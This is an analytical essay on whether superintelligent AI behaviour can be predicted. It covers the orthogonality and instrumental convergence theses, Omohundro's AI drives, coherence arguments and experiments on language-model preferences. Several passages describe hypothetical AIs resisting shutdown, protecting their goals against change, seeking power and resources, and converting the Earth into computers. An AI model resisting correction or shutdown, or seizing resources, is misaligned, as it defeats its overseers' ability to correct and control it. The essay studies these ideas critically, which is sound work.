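Vinge made another concession that may matter more. He came to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no greater than a human intellect. The superhuman would correlate vast amounts of information unconsciously, and something "not much deeper than a human" would, in effect, make decisions based on the results. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Sullivan thought that company bosses are already in this position, because their decisions rest on more prior work than any one mind could do. If Vinge is right, outsiders might understand what the superhuman was trying to do, and even why, without understanding how it knew what would work.

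### Could a human mind follow a superhuman one?

Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison, arguing that minds don't form a ladder on which each can understand only those at or below its own level. Goldfish fail to understand people because they apparently can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and also know a good deal about minds in general from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals. Hanson said that even some very stupid computer programs can take in most things that people care to explain to them in enough detail. Individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that none of their members understands, so he saw no fixed limit on the complexity humanity as a whole could handle.

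This seems right about explanation, but following an explanation is very different from predicting. An amateur who reads a chess grandmaster's notes on a game may understand why each move was good but would not have found the moves. The grandmaster must also be willing to write the notes.

Sullivan argued more boldly that human beings, or many of them, can act as universal computers, since with enough paper they can carry out any procedure a computer can. He concluded that a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. It might grasp at once what takes us centuries, but a broad-minded human with enough time and data could understand it too.

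In a July 1998 exchange that Hanson joined, Sullivan argued from this that the idea of a magical superintelligence produced through AI "seems a bit incoherent". He said that people argue AI is possible by relying on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds roughly that one general kind of machine can carry out every computation, and then suppose that the resulting machine does something no such machine could do. Those two claims do contradict each other, but someone can believe in superhuman minds without believing that they would think uncomputable thoughts. Vinge replied that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

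In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called Sullivan's thesis "flat wrong" even for ordinary computation. He described a *complexity barrier* and a *simplicity barrier* to understanding what comes after the Singularity.

The complexity barrier arises when a process is too large for a human brain to represent. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and is in one of a finite number of states at each step. Yudkowsky imagined a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10^18 states could produce. A person with unlimited time and paper could work through it one step at a time, but would not understand it. A human brain has only about 10^14 synapses, or one for every 10,000 states, so it could not represent the whole process or notice its patterns.

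Yudkowsky doubted that even a superintelligence would deal in quintillions of states, so he added a version that doesn't depend on size. A short program might have so many properties interacting at so many levels that a human brain could hold the code but not the facts about what it does. A dog could perhaps learn to push a Turing machine's tokens around. Similarly, he said, if he simulated all another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts.

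Simulating something isn't enough to understand it, and on this point Yudkowsky's argument seems stronger than Sullivan's. But something can be too complex to understand in detail and still be predictable in some respects. The record of a million fair coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself, so nobody could hold it in their head. Yet anyone who knows some statistics can predict that the number of heads will be between 498,500 and 501,500, and will be right about 997 times in 1,000. Yudkowsky accepted something similar. He said he might even bet that the behaviour humans could observe would obey a few simple rules, and he claimed only that the internal processes of superintelligences would be incomprehensible, "if not necessarily the external goals".

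The simplicity barrier concerns the assumptions forecasters take for granted. Yudkowsky thought that people imagine the Singularity by modifying the present world, much as programmers patch old code because they lack the patience to rewrite it. A superintelligence would not have that reason to keep what already existed. He expected three foundations of ordinary life to disappear: evolution, game theory, and physics on the everyday scale. For example, a basketball in flight uses septillions of particles to compute one simple integral, and he thought a superintelligence would put those particles to better use. His test for any argument about life after the Singularity was whether you could explain it to an AI that had no assumptions.

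That test is useful and would rule out much futurism, but some arguments might still pass it. Broderick, who also doubted that the lessons of history would survive, made exceptions for "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics", and Yudkowsky's own list leaves the deeper laws of physics alone. In his comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky even wrote that after a last sunrise, the Earth and Sun would be reshaped into computing elements. Even if that forecast is wrong, it shows that he thought some of the future could be predicted.

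### What is left to rule out

Finney (1998), a contributor to the mailing list, argued that we might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to appreciating posthuman thought. Finney was responding to the common claim that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, which understand nothing about us. Insects don't understand anything else either, Finney pointed out, but their built-in responses amount to a rough model of the world. To a considerable extent, that model works as well on people as it does on other things. Butterflies avoid large animals, which saves some of them from collectors, and fleas, lice and cockroaches have done very well living with humans.

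The comparison is only partly encouraging. A butterfly's model covers the collector with a net but not the developer who turns the meadow into a car park, which kills more butterflies. Cockroaches evolved their responses over many generations in which the badly adapted ones died, and humanity may not have that many generations to adapt to superhumans.

The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed a source of predictions that requires no practice. He began by defining prediction as giving different possible futures unequal probabilities. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but on the available evidence Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. Complete unpredictability would mean giving every possible future the same probability, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that we could do no better.

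It is also hard to say what the claim would mean. If the possible futures are "a universe of park benches" and "anything else", equal probabilities give the benches a one-half chance. Adding "a universe of libraries" to the list lowers that to a third, though nobody has learned anything. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, made fun of the idea by announcing that he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin, and discovered what would happen at the Singularity.

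Nielsen tried to predict better than chance by working out what even a dominant AI could not do. This does not require knowing what future machines will look like. Special relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 researchers showed, using only facts known since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies unknown quantum states. Nielsen also gave an example from computer science, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. It is solvable in principle, but even modestly sized cases take too much computing to solve in practice.

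Vinge recalled once suggesting, or having a character suggest, that after the Singularity any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable. He agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

So a model with a superhuman mind does rule out some outcomes, but these limits come from physics and mathematics. They would apply equally to a future of blind competition, or to one in which nothing much happens. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political or economic life after the Singularity. A model with a superhuman mind is informative only if it excludes some outcomes because of that mind.

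### What an outsider would see

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubts that people could watch a superhuman mind and learn from it for long. He imagines a society of software minds and asks how their progress would look to ordinary people who do not take part.

In an inward explosion, the minds turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. Their activity speeds up until outsiders can follow it only by studying recordings in slow motion, with a growing delay. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up, and the outsiders can measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. It might look to them like an interesting physical object, such as a black hole seen from a safe distance, rather than a society.

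He supports this with a result from information theory. Compression removes regularities, so maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. A society of software would have good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory, and the more efficiently it stored its thoughts, the more its activity might look like noise.

If Hutter is right, the outsiders could no longer run the tests that distinguish agents from other processes. They couldn't vary the effects of the system's actions to see whether it responded, because they couldn't pick out its actions. They therefore couldn't tell a world containing a chooser from one containing only a very complicated process. Vinge raised a similar possibility in 1998, writing that we might not recognise our creation as an intelligence at all, but see it as "just another force of nature".

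But this applies only to a mind that keeps to itself. An encrypted hard disk looks like noise, but its owner may use the data on it to plan a canal, and people can see the canal. Similarly, a mind that changes the world outside its computers has to arrange matter in some particular way, which people can observe. In what Hutter calls an outward explosion, the minds convert more and more matter into computers. Outsiders then compete for resources with something much more capable. They probably lose and flee, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape, with only the speed of light as a theoretical limit. Hutter considers the thoughts of these minds beyond us, but he reaches this quite definite forecast from the single assumption that they want more computing power.

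### Predicting the result without the moves

For example, a club chess player facing a far stronger opponent usually can't predict the opponent's next move. If she could predict every move, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. Yet she can predict quite confidently that she will lose.

The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to rank players, puts numbers on this. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is:

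E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For equal players, D is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a gap of 800, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so that player should score about 99 points over a hundred games.

| Rating advantage | Expected score of the stronger player |
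|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player generally gets worse at guessing individual moves but better at guessing the result. Some moves remain easy to guess, such as recapturing a queen, but the interesting ones don't. Yudkowsky later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. We can call a forecast of what the agent will achieve an *outcome-level prediction*.

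This answers the argument that a model with a superhuman chooser must be empty. A person would have to think as well as the superhuman mind to predict each of its choices, but not to predict where those choices lead. Using the optimisation measure from earlier, an observer can rank the possible outcomes by what the agent wants and predict that the actual one will fall in some very small fraction at the top, without knowing which outcome it will be or how the agent will get there. The observer can rule out the other outcomes because of the agent's choices, just as the strong player on the other side of the board is the only reason to expect this particular king to fall.

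The outcome of a chess game is easier to predict than the future, however, partly because ratings summarise past results. The club player expects her opponent to win because that opponent has beaten many other people. Nobody has such a record for the first superhuman mind, so confidence in its success has to come from an argument that skill at tested tasks will carry over to untested ones.

Chess also allows the better player to win, whereas in noughts and crosses any competent adult can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Much of the debate about superintelligence is over whether the world is more like chess or noughts and crosses. Max More, who expected a surge of progress but no Singularity, thought that even a great intellect would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions. Nielsen's limits are also relevant here. An outcome-level prediction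 should therefore be that the agent will get what it wants *as far as anyone could*.

The formula also uses only the difference between the ratings. If two players are each rated 800 points above the observer, each has an expected score of 0.5 against the other, so she can't predict from their high ratings which of them will win. This will matter if there turn out to be many superhuman minds.

### What if nobody knows the goal?

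The biggest difference is that everybody knows what a chess player is trying to do. Imagine that the strong player's opponent is a small child, and that he may have decided to let the child win. Losing on purpose is easy, since he can simply resign. If p is the probability that he wants to win, and his rating advantage is 800 points, his expected score is:

p × 0.99 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.99p

When p is one half, this comes to 0.495, so despite the man's skill, the observer can predict the winner about as well as she could if the players were equally strong. She can still expect a lopsided result in one direction or the other, rather than a close game. To predict who will win, she needs to find out what the man intends instead of studying his chess further.

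Bostrom's comment for the 1998 debate suggests how one might do this for a superintelligence, using what he called the *track hypothesis*. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or perhaps become it, so they should be able to influence its values. If they make no serious mistake, it will have their values. A forecaster can therefore list the values that influential people are fairly likely to hold around the time somebody builds it. Each value has an *attractor*, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom expected the world to settle into one of these attractors. Gradually, or perhaps very quickly, the matter in every colonised region of space would take on whatever structure the dominant value favours most. The future would resemble a set of railway tracks with separate termini, and once events were on one track, they would follow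 it to its end.

A forecaster with ten candidates for what the superintelligence values does not know which of ten worlds to expect, but the model still rules out every world that is not close to the best possible by one of those ten standards. That includes any world as muddled as the present one, which is presumably not close to the best by any of them.

It also depends on three strong assumptions. The superintelligence has to keep the values it starts with, which is a separate and difficult question. It has to be able to overcome whatever resists it. Its values also have to be definite enough to have a maximum, and many people's values are not. A person may want friendship, fairness, good music and quiet without having any view about how to trade one for another across a galaxy. If the creators' values are like that, a forecaster who knew them still could not tell which track the world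 was on, because those values would not determine a single track.

Bostrom also thought that even if we knew the dominant value was pleasure, it might be hard to calculate what physical structure would contain the most of it. We might know in the abstract what the future held and still have no idea what it would be like to live there, since nobody can imagine experiences far more blissful than any they have had. He granted that posthumans could, in this sense, be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but thought this would not stop unenhanced humans from usefully predicting many aspects of posthuman behaviour.

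A forecaster can sometimes manage with much less than a full list of a superintelligence's values. Yudkowsky thought that humanity's fate depended on three questions about superintelligences: whether they need atoms for anything or care about efficiency, whether they consider humans valuable, and, if they do, whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they want the atoms and don't value humans, "we're dead". If they value humans and would force the upgrade, people become superintelligences themselves. If they neither need the atoms nor value humans, they probably leave us alone or let us have all the computing capacity we want. This model is usable even by somebody who can't answer the questions. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't, as he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three, which changed every month.

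Bostrom also made one forecast without specifying any values. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Presumably he thought more matter and energy would help with almost any goal, from libraries to park benches. But a superintelligence that wanted to be left in peace, or wanted the stars to stay as they are, might not go anywhere, or might go only to stop others. Forecasts like this depend on how common such goals would be among the minds people might actually build.

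### Why total unpredictability would leave nothing to do

Bostrom also objected to people who define the Singularity by its unpredictability. If they really believed nobody could know anything about the world beyond it, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate what difference their actions would make.

Expected utility makes the point exact. Somebody choosing between two actions, A and B, should compare the probabilities that each gives to every possible outcome *o*, weighted by U(*o*), how good the outcome is:

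EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P(*o* | A) − P(*o* | B)] × U(*o*)

If nothing anyone does now affects the probabilities of outcomes after the Singularity, every difference in the square brackets is zero, and so is the sum, however good or bad those outcomes are. Careful engineering would then give the post-Singularity world the same prospects as reckless engineering.

This shows that total unpredictability is a much stronger claim than ordinary uncertainty. Someone who thinks careful work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent is about as uncertain as anyone could be about how things will turn out, but still has a reason to be careful. To remove that reason, a sceptic would have to show that the difference is exactly zero or that nobody could ever tell which way it goes, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish either. This does not prove that the future is predictable.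 Our actions might make no foreseeable difference, and it would be wishful thinking to reject that idea just because it is discouraging.

Hardly anyone who has written about the Singularity acts as if we could predict nothing about what follows it. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two states that each believe the first to achieve superintelligence will win a final victory. They spy on one another with better and better technology, and the race narrows to a few last hours in which both sides take very big risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event" and hoped for a slow transition because he considered it much safer. Anyone who prefers a slow transition for that reason thinks that how the Singularity begins will affect how it ends.

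## Would a superhuman intelligence have goals stable enough to choose by?

Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, the world settles into whatever state the first superintelligence values most. This assumes that the superintelligence keeps its initial values. Without that assumption, a forecaster who knew exactly what the builders wanted could still know little about the long run. If the machine's goals never settled, or kept conflicting, its intelligence might not move the world toward any particular state.

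### Two opinions from 1998

In his comment for Hanson's debate, Bostrom treated the stability of values as almost obvious. He thought a superintelligence could go on wanting park benches forever, because it need not have a human psychology. He rejected the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and adopt a worthier purpose. He thought this was at most a law of human psychology, and he wasn't sure it was even that.

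Yudkowsky, by contrast, told his readers, "No, your pet motivation isn't going to make it." He distinguished arbitrary goals, which somebody has simply imposed, from logical goals, which have reasons behind them. An AI that keeps redesigning itself has to preserve its goals through many changes of architecture and outlook. If it loses a logical goal along the way, it can work the goal out again from the reasons, but it has no way to recover an arbitrary one. Yudkowsky gave an 85 per cent chance that, at least in AIs humans could design, there is some point past which the logical goals are certain to win. Even if they could lose, he thought it nearly certain that they wouldn't. He noted that people had long been replacing the goals evolution gave them with their own, and he made fun of those who expected their transformed selves to go on enjoying chocolate.

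The argument is that a lost goal stays lost, so even a small risk adds up over many redesigns. If each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of losing an arbitrary goal, the chance that the goal survives 500 redesigns is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. But this treats the loss as an accident that the machine does nothing to prevent. A machine that wanted park benches would have a reason to check that each new design still wanted them, and it would presumably get better at checking. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with every redesign, the goal has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving, no matter how many redesigns follow.

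Yudkowsky also assumed that moral questions have true answers, which a superintelligence would discover and then act on. He didn't know what the answers were, though he thought the experience of pleasure was the most plausible candidate. He gave a moderate probability to the superintelligence discovering that every goal has zero value, in which case it would stop. He considered it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence might keep an arbitrary goal, perhaps one that humans had programmed, and he warned people not to try it.

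Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected a superintelligence to pursue a definite goal, except in the case where the machine stops, so they were closer than they seem on whether the future contains a chooser. They disagreed about whether its makers can influence that goal. Bostrom thought the makers choose it, while Yudkowsky thought nearly all superintelligences would end up with the same goal whatever their makers chose, and that nobody yet knew what it was.

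### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave up his position in stages, which he later described in a series of essays. *That Tiny Note of Discord* traces his first doubt to 2000. At the time, he believed that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to oppose it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute. So he began working out how to write a fallback morality into a machine, in case superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic.

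At that stage it was only a contingency plan, but it made him think about the details. By June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was treating benevolence as a property that designers have to produce. His example is a planet whose inhabitants fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The designers of a friendly traffic controller would have to make it care about preventing accidents, but it could then find out for itself which side was safer, without being given either party's answer. Yudkowsky still hoped that a perfect design would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was.

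*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the final break, which came from an unfinished science-fiction story. In the story, a physical effect limited the future to a narrow range of outcomes, though it was neither a mind nor a form of evolution. Thinking about it led Yudkowsky to separate two parts of an agent that he had been treating as one: a model that links actions to their results, and a standard for ranking those results. A better model makes the agent more capable, but the same model works equally well with any standard. He concluded that his 1997 design would have destroyed humanity for nothing, because it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

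He later attributed his original mistake to treating "right" as though it meant an argument that would persuade every possible mind. This diagnosis seems correct. Even if there are moral truths, we would need a further argument to show that every machine that learned them would care about them.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the separation between intelligence and goals its usual name, the *orthogonality thesis*. The thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

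Much of Bostrom's argument depends on this narrow definition. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being, but a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan better than anyone alive.

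There are small exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible but not easy to build.

That last point limits what the thesis can show. The thesis answers the claim that no superintelligence could care only about park benches, but it leaves open whether the methods people actually use will tend to produce machines with recognisably human concerns, or with no strong concerns at all.

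An intelligent machine could presumably reflect on its goals and sometimes reject them. But it would need some standard to judge them by, and the obvious source is the goals themselves. A machine that wanted only park benches would keep that goal, because keeping it would lead to more benches. A person who wants both to smoke and to live to ninety has more to reconsider, because each desire is a reason to get rid of the other. So reflection is more likely to change conflicting goals than strange ones, and a machine that learned its goals from humans might well start with conflicting ones.

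### Reasons to keep a goal

Bostrom's thesis leaves open whether a goal will last. The best-known argument that it will comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He expects any sufficiently advanced AI to have several tendencies unless its designers explicitly counteract them. One is to protect its utility function, which is its way of scoring outcomes.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a book-loving machine that an arsonist tries to persuade to burn books. The machine would be delighted with the fires if it changed, but it uses its present standard to decide whether to change, and that standard counts the books saved, not its later satisfaction. If it expects to save 1,000 books as it is and none after the change, it should refuse.

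Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity* and thinks that for software it may be more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself has no special reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives. He suggests that tracking goals might be more useful than tracking individuals in a population of programs that swap memories and skills.

Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions:

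- An agent might take on a new goal to make a promise or threat believable. For instance, it could come to value revenge for its own sake and let its rivals see that it had, so that they would leave it alone.
- Others may have preferences about its goals, and it may gain by pleasing or frustrating them.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.
- A rarely used part of a goal may cost more to store than it is worth.

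Omohundro calls such cases odd, but the first two might not be odd in a world with many powerful agents, where being trusted or feared could be very useful. A lone superintelligence would rarely have these reasons to alter itself. So the argument for stable goals best supports the idea of a single chooser if we already assume there is only one.

Several philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can change a goal without failing to take the means to its ends. While the agent has the goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires. Once it has dropped the goal, the goal no longer gives it a reason to act.

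If that is right, Omohundro cannot say that an agent whose goals simply drift has made a mistake. But that does not settle whether an agent's goals will drift. The book-loving machine considers the arsonist's offer while it still loves books, and if it selects actions by their expected results, it will expect bad results from accepting. The timing problem seems more serious for changes the machine is never asked to choose, such as a slow shift caused by continual learning. A planner would guard against these only if it foresaw them.

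It can also be unclear what counts as the same goal. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called Roko argued that decision theory assumes a fixed list of possible states of the world and a fixed language for describing them, and that a mind growing in intelligence would soon outgrow both. Imagine that eighteenth-century chemists built a machine to keep the air as free as possible of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. When the machine learns that phlogiston doesn't exist, it can't work out from its goal what to do next. It might try to prevent fires, or reduce carbon dioxide, or conclude that it has already succeeded. Each option preserves something of the original goal, so wanting to preserve the goal doesn't help the machine choose between them. This may be the most defensible part of Yudkowsky's early view, since growing intelligence can unsettle a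 mind's goals, though it doesn't push them towards moral truth.

### The money pump

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the agent has a consistent goal to protect. Omohundro thought inconsistent agents would become consistent, because inconsistency leaves them worse off by their own standards.

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a dollar for each swap it considers an improvement. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers.

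| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | B | $1 |
| 2 | B and $1 | C | $2 |
| 3 | C and $1 | A | $3 |

The agent ends with what it had at the start, but three dollars poorer, even though each trade looked like a good deal. Economists call this a *money pump*, and the trader can repeat it until the agent has no money left.

No utility function can represent such preferences. If u(A), u(B) and u(C) are the scores of the three items, the agent's choices require u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

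An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even if nobody exploits it. Omohundro describes a traveller with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago, who keeps driving from one to the next and using up petrol. He adds that competitors in markets and in nature have an incentive to find such weaknesses, so competition tends to remove them, but only the ones somebody is already exploiting. A machine able to inspect itself could look for all its weaknesses, and would want to repair any that wasted more resources than the repair would use. Omohundro expected such a machine to end up behaving like the rational agent of economics, which maximises expected utility.

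Even if he is right, the repair doesn't settle what the agent will want. It can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences:

- If it gives up preferring A to C, it ranks C first.
- If it gives up preferring C to B, it ranks B first.
- If it gives up preferring B to A, it ranks A first.

Each of the three repairs stops the money pump, so an observer who knew the agent's original preferences, and knew it would become consistent, still could not predict which of the three items it would finally pursue. For anyone trying to predict a superintelligence from its early behaviour, this uncertainty could matter as much as whether it becomes consistent at all.

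### From avoiding losses to pursuing a goal

Coherence arguments start from the premise that an inconsistent agent can be exploited and conclude that an advanced agent will maximise a utility function. Critics of these arguments include the AI researcher Rohin Shah and the philosopher Elliott Thornley. These arguments can fail in at least three places.

An agent may escape a particular pump by looking ahead. Suppose it knows the three offers are coming, and that refusing one ends the dealing. It can see that if it held C, it would pay to get A back. So when it holds B, accepting the second offer means finishing with A, which it likes less than B. It therefore refuses, and finishes with B for a single dollar, which it considers a fair price. Its preferences are still circular, but this trader has failed to exploit them. Circular preferences therefore don't always lead to losing money, but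 foresight is not a general cure, because a trader who could keep returning with new offers might still succeed.

Some agents can avoid exploitation without ranking every option. Somebody may have no preference between a painting and a piano, and still have none when ten dollars is added to the painting. They might swap the painting and the ten dollars for the piano, then swap the piano for the painting alone, and so lose ten dollars for nothing. They can prevent this by never accepting anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. They can still choose either the piano or the painting with the money, but they will never end up with the painting alone. Their preferences remain incomplete, so no single utility function describes them.

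For such a person, we can rule out only the painting and can't predict which of the other two outcomes will happen. If a superintelligence had many values that it couldn't weigh against one another, we might be able to rule out only futures that were worse by every one of those values, which would leave a very large range open.

The third difficulty is that maximising a utility function may not mean very much. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Roko offered a short program that alternates between outputting A and B forever as an example of something that does not maximise utility. Another reader replied that it perfectly maximises a function that scores 1 for alternating and 0 for everything else. Roko answered that if a utility function can score whole histories, then every agent trivially maximises one. A further reply defended scoring histories, arguing that many things people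 value, such as pleasure, take time and would not show up in a snapshot of the world.

Both sides seem to have a point. A theory that can score only snapshots of the world leaves out too much of what people want. But if a theory allows any score for any history, it rules out no behavior. Even the agent that paid three dollars to get A back fits the theory, if its score is highest for paying three dollars and ending up where it started. To predict anything, we have to add that the agent's utility depends on a fairly simple feature of the world, such as the number of park benches, and not on the agent's own movements. The money pump gives no reason to add this. A machine with no preferences about the world could not be pumped, because it would never pay for a swap, but it also would not work toward any outcome.

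Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that he did not regard humans as maximisers of expected utility. Humans have still taken over most of the planet, so an agent can be quite muddled and have a large influence. But it would be hard to deduce the present state of the Earth from a list of what people wanted.

### How much follows from having some goal or other?

Bostrom thought that one could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal. He argued in his *instrumental convergence thesis* that certain intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off, because it can't win games while off, and steals computing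 power to play better. He compares it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

If the thesis is true, the model of a superintelligence making choices becomes much more useful, because we could use it to rule out some outcomes without knowing what the superintelligence wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether Sia is more likely to choose some kinds of action than chance would suggest. Chance here means that each of the n available actions has a probability of 1/n.

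Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines: that money, technology and so on would be useful for Sia to *have*, and that it would be rational for Sia to *pursue* them. Thorstad also objects to combining them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his projects, but he is not trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to invent new technology would delay the milk.

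Even keeping one's goals can sometimes be irrational. Gallow describes an agent, Sia, that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes Sia want only to press the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button switches the goal back. Sia has no reason to protect its present goal, because pursuing that goal means pressing the button that changes it.

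Still, Gallow finds that random desires make Sia more likely than chance to choose actions that leave less to luck, actions that preserve its desires, and actions that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list.

A small example shows how chance affects which action Sia prefers. Suppose Sia has three actions to choose from. One leads to a certain outcome, and each of the others leads with equal probability to one of two further outcomes. If how much Sia likes each of the five outcomes is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the certain action is the best of the three about 37 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 32 per cent. Averaging over two outcomes pulls the value of the uncertain actions towards the middle, so they are less often the best and less often the worst. The bias is real, but too small to rely on when predicting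 humanity's future.

The bias towards later choices can be larger. If one door leads to a single room, and another leads to a corridor from which Sia can enter any of three rooms, then Sia's favourite of the four rooms is behind the second door three times out of four. Being switched off usually leaves few choices, but whether we should expect Sia to avoid it depends on the decision Sia faces. Gallow acknowledged in replies to readers that the biases he describes can work against each other. An action that leaves more choices open may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger in a complicated case.

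Critics objected that desires are not scattered at random like this. In Gallow's model, you can't infer anything about how much Sia likes a world with a thousand and one park benches from how much it likes a world with a thousand. A real agent would usually value similar worlds similarly. With more resources, a machine could also more fully achieve many of the goals people might give it, such as making money or proving theorems. Gallow replied that he was using standard decision theory, and that anyone who disliked his probability distribution over desires should say which one they preferred.

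That is a fair demand, but meeting it requires knowing what kinds of machines people are likely to build. Bostrom's predictions look strong if most of those machines have goals like "as many theorems as possible", and much weaker if most have goals like fetching the milk. The predictions therefore depend on the machines' goals, but the convergence thesis was supposed to let us predict behavior without knowing them.

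*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. A fortune gives an agent more power than a seat in parliament for some purposes and less for others. The convergence claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because such power includes almost everything the alternatives offer.

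This fits a superintelligence that is already close to dominating the world, but using it as evidence that one will get there would be circular. An agent that wants power also would not necessarily want it above everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to states, which often seek power without destroying every competitor, since they may care at least modestly about people in other countries. To forecast what a powerful agent will do, we need to know how strong its desires are as well as what they are.

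Gallow's result favours lasting goals more than his title suggests. He most directly confirms a tendency to preserve desires, which Bostrom's tracks depend on. The case of the two buttons is rather contrived, and a typical random goal is better served if the agent keeps it. A consistent planner would therefore probably keep its goals, but the decision theory does not show that superhuman machines will be consistent planners.

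### Testing the goals of existing systems

Experiments on language models might give some guidance. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), looks for consistent preferences in these models. The obvious way to test for these is to present outcomes in pairs, ask which the model prefers, and look for cycles like the one in the money pump.

With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A system that chose between each pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in about a quarter of the groups, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. A rate close to zero would be far below chance.

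But consistent choices don't prove that a system has goals. A program that always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, yet it would care about nothing. Experimenters can detect this rule by rewording the outcomes. They can also reverse the order of the options, or let the system answer that it has no preference, which a forced choice between two options would hide. The hardest part is finding out whether the answers are related to what the system does when its actions have consequences. A model might rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and ignore the ranking while booking flights or writing software.

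If AI systems' preferences became more consistent as the systems became more capable, and also predicted their actions, that would be good evidence for the model in which a superhuman intelligence makes choices. A forecaster could then study the preferences of early systems, but couldn't assume that later systems would inherit them unchanged, because a cycle of preferences can be repaired in three ways. If the consistency disappeared when someone reworded the questions, it would be an effect of the wording rather than evidence of stable preferences.

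*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks about mistakes instead, and whether the errors that AI systems make on harder tasks are systematic or scattered. Statisticians have a standard way of separating the two. If a system attempts the same problem many times, then:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far its answers spread around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A system that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 4. The average squared error is 4 in both cases, but only the first system always errs in the same direction.

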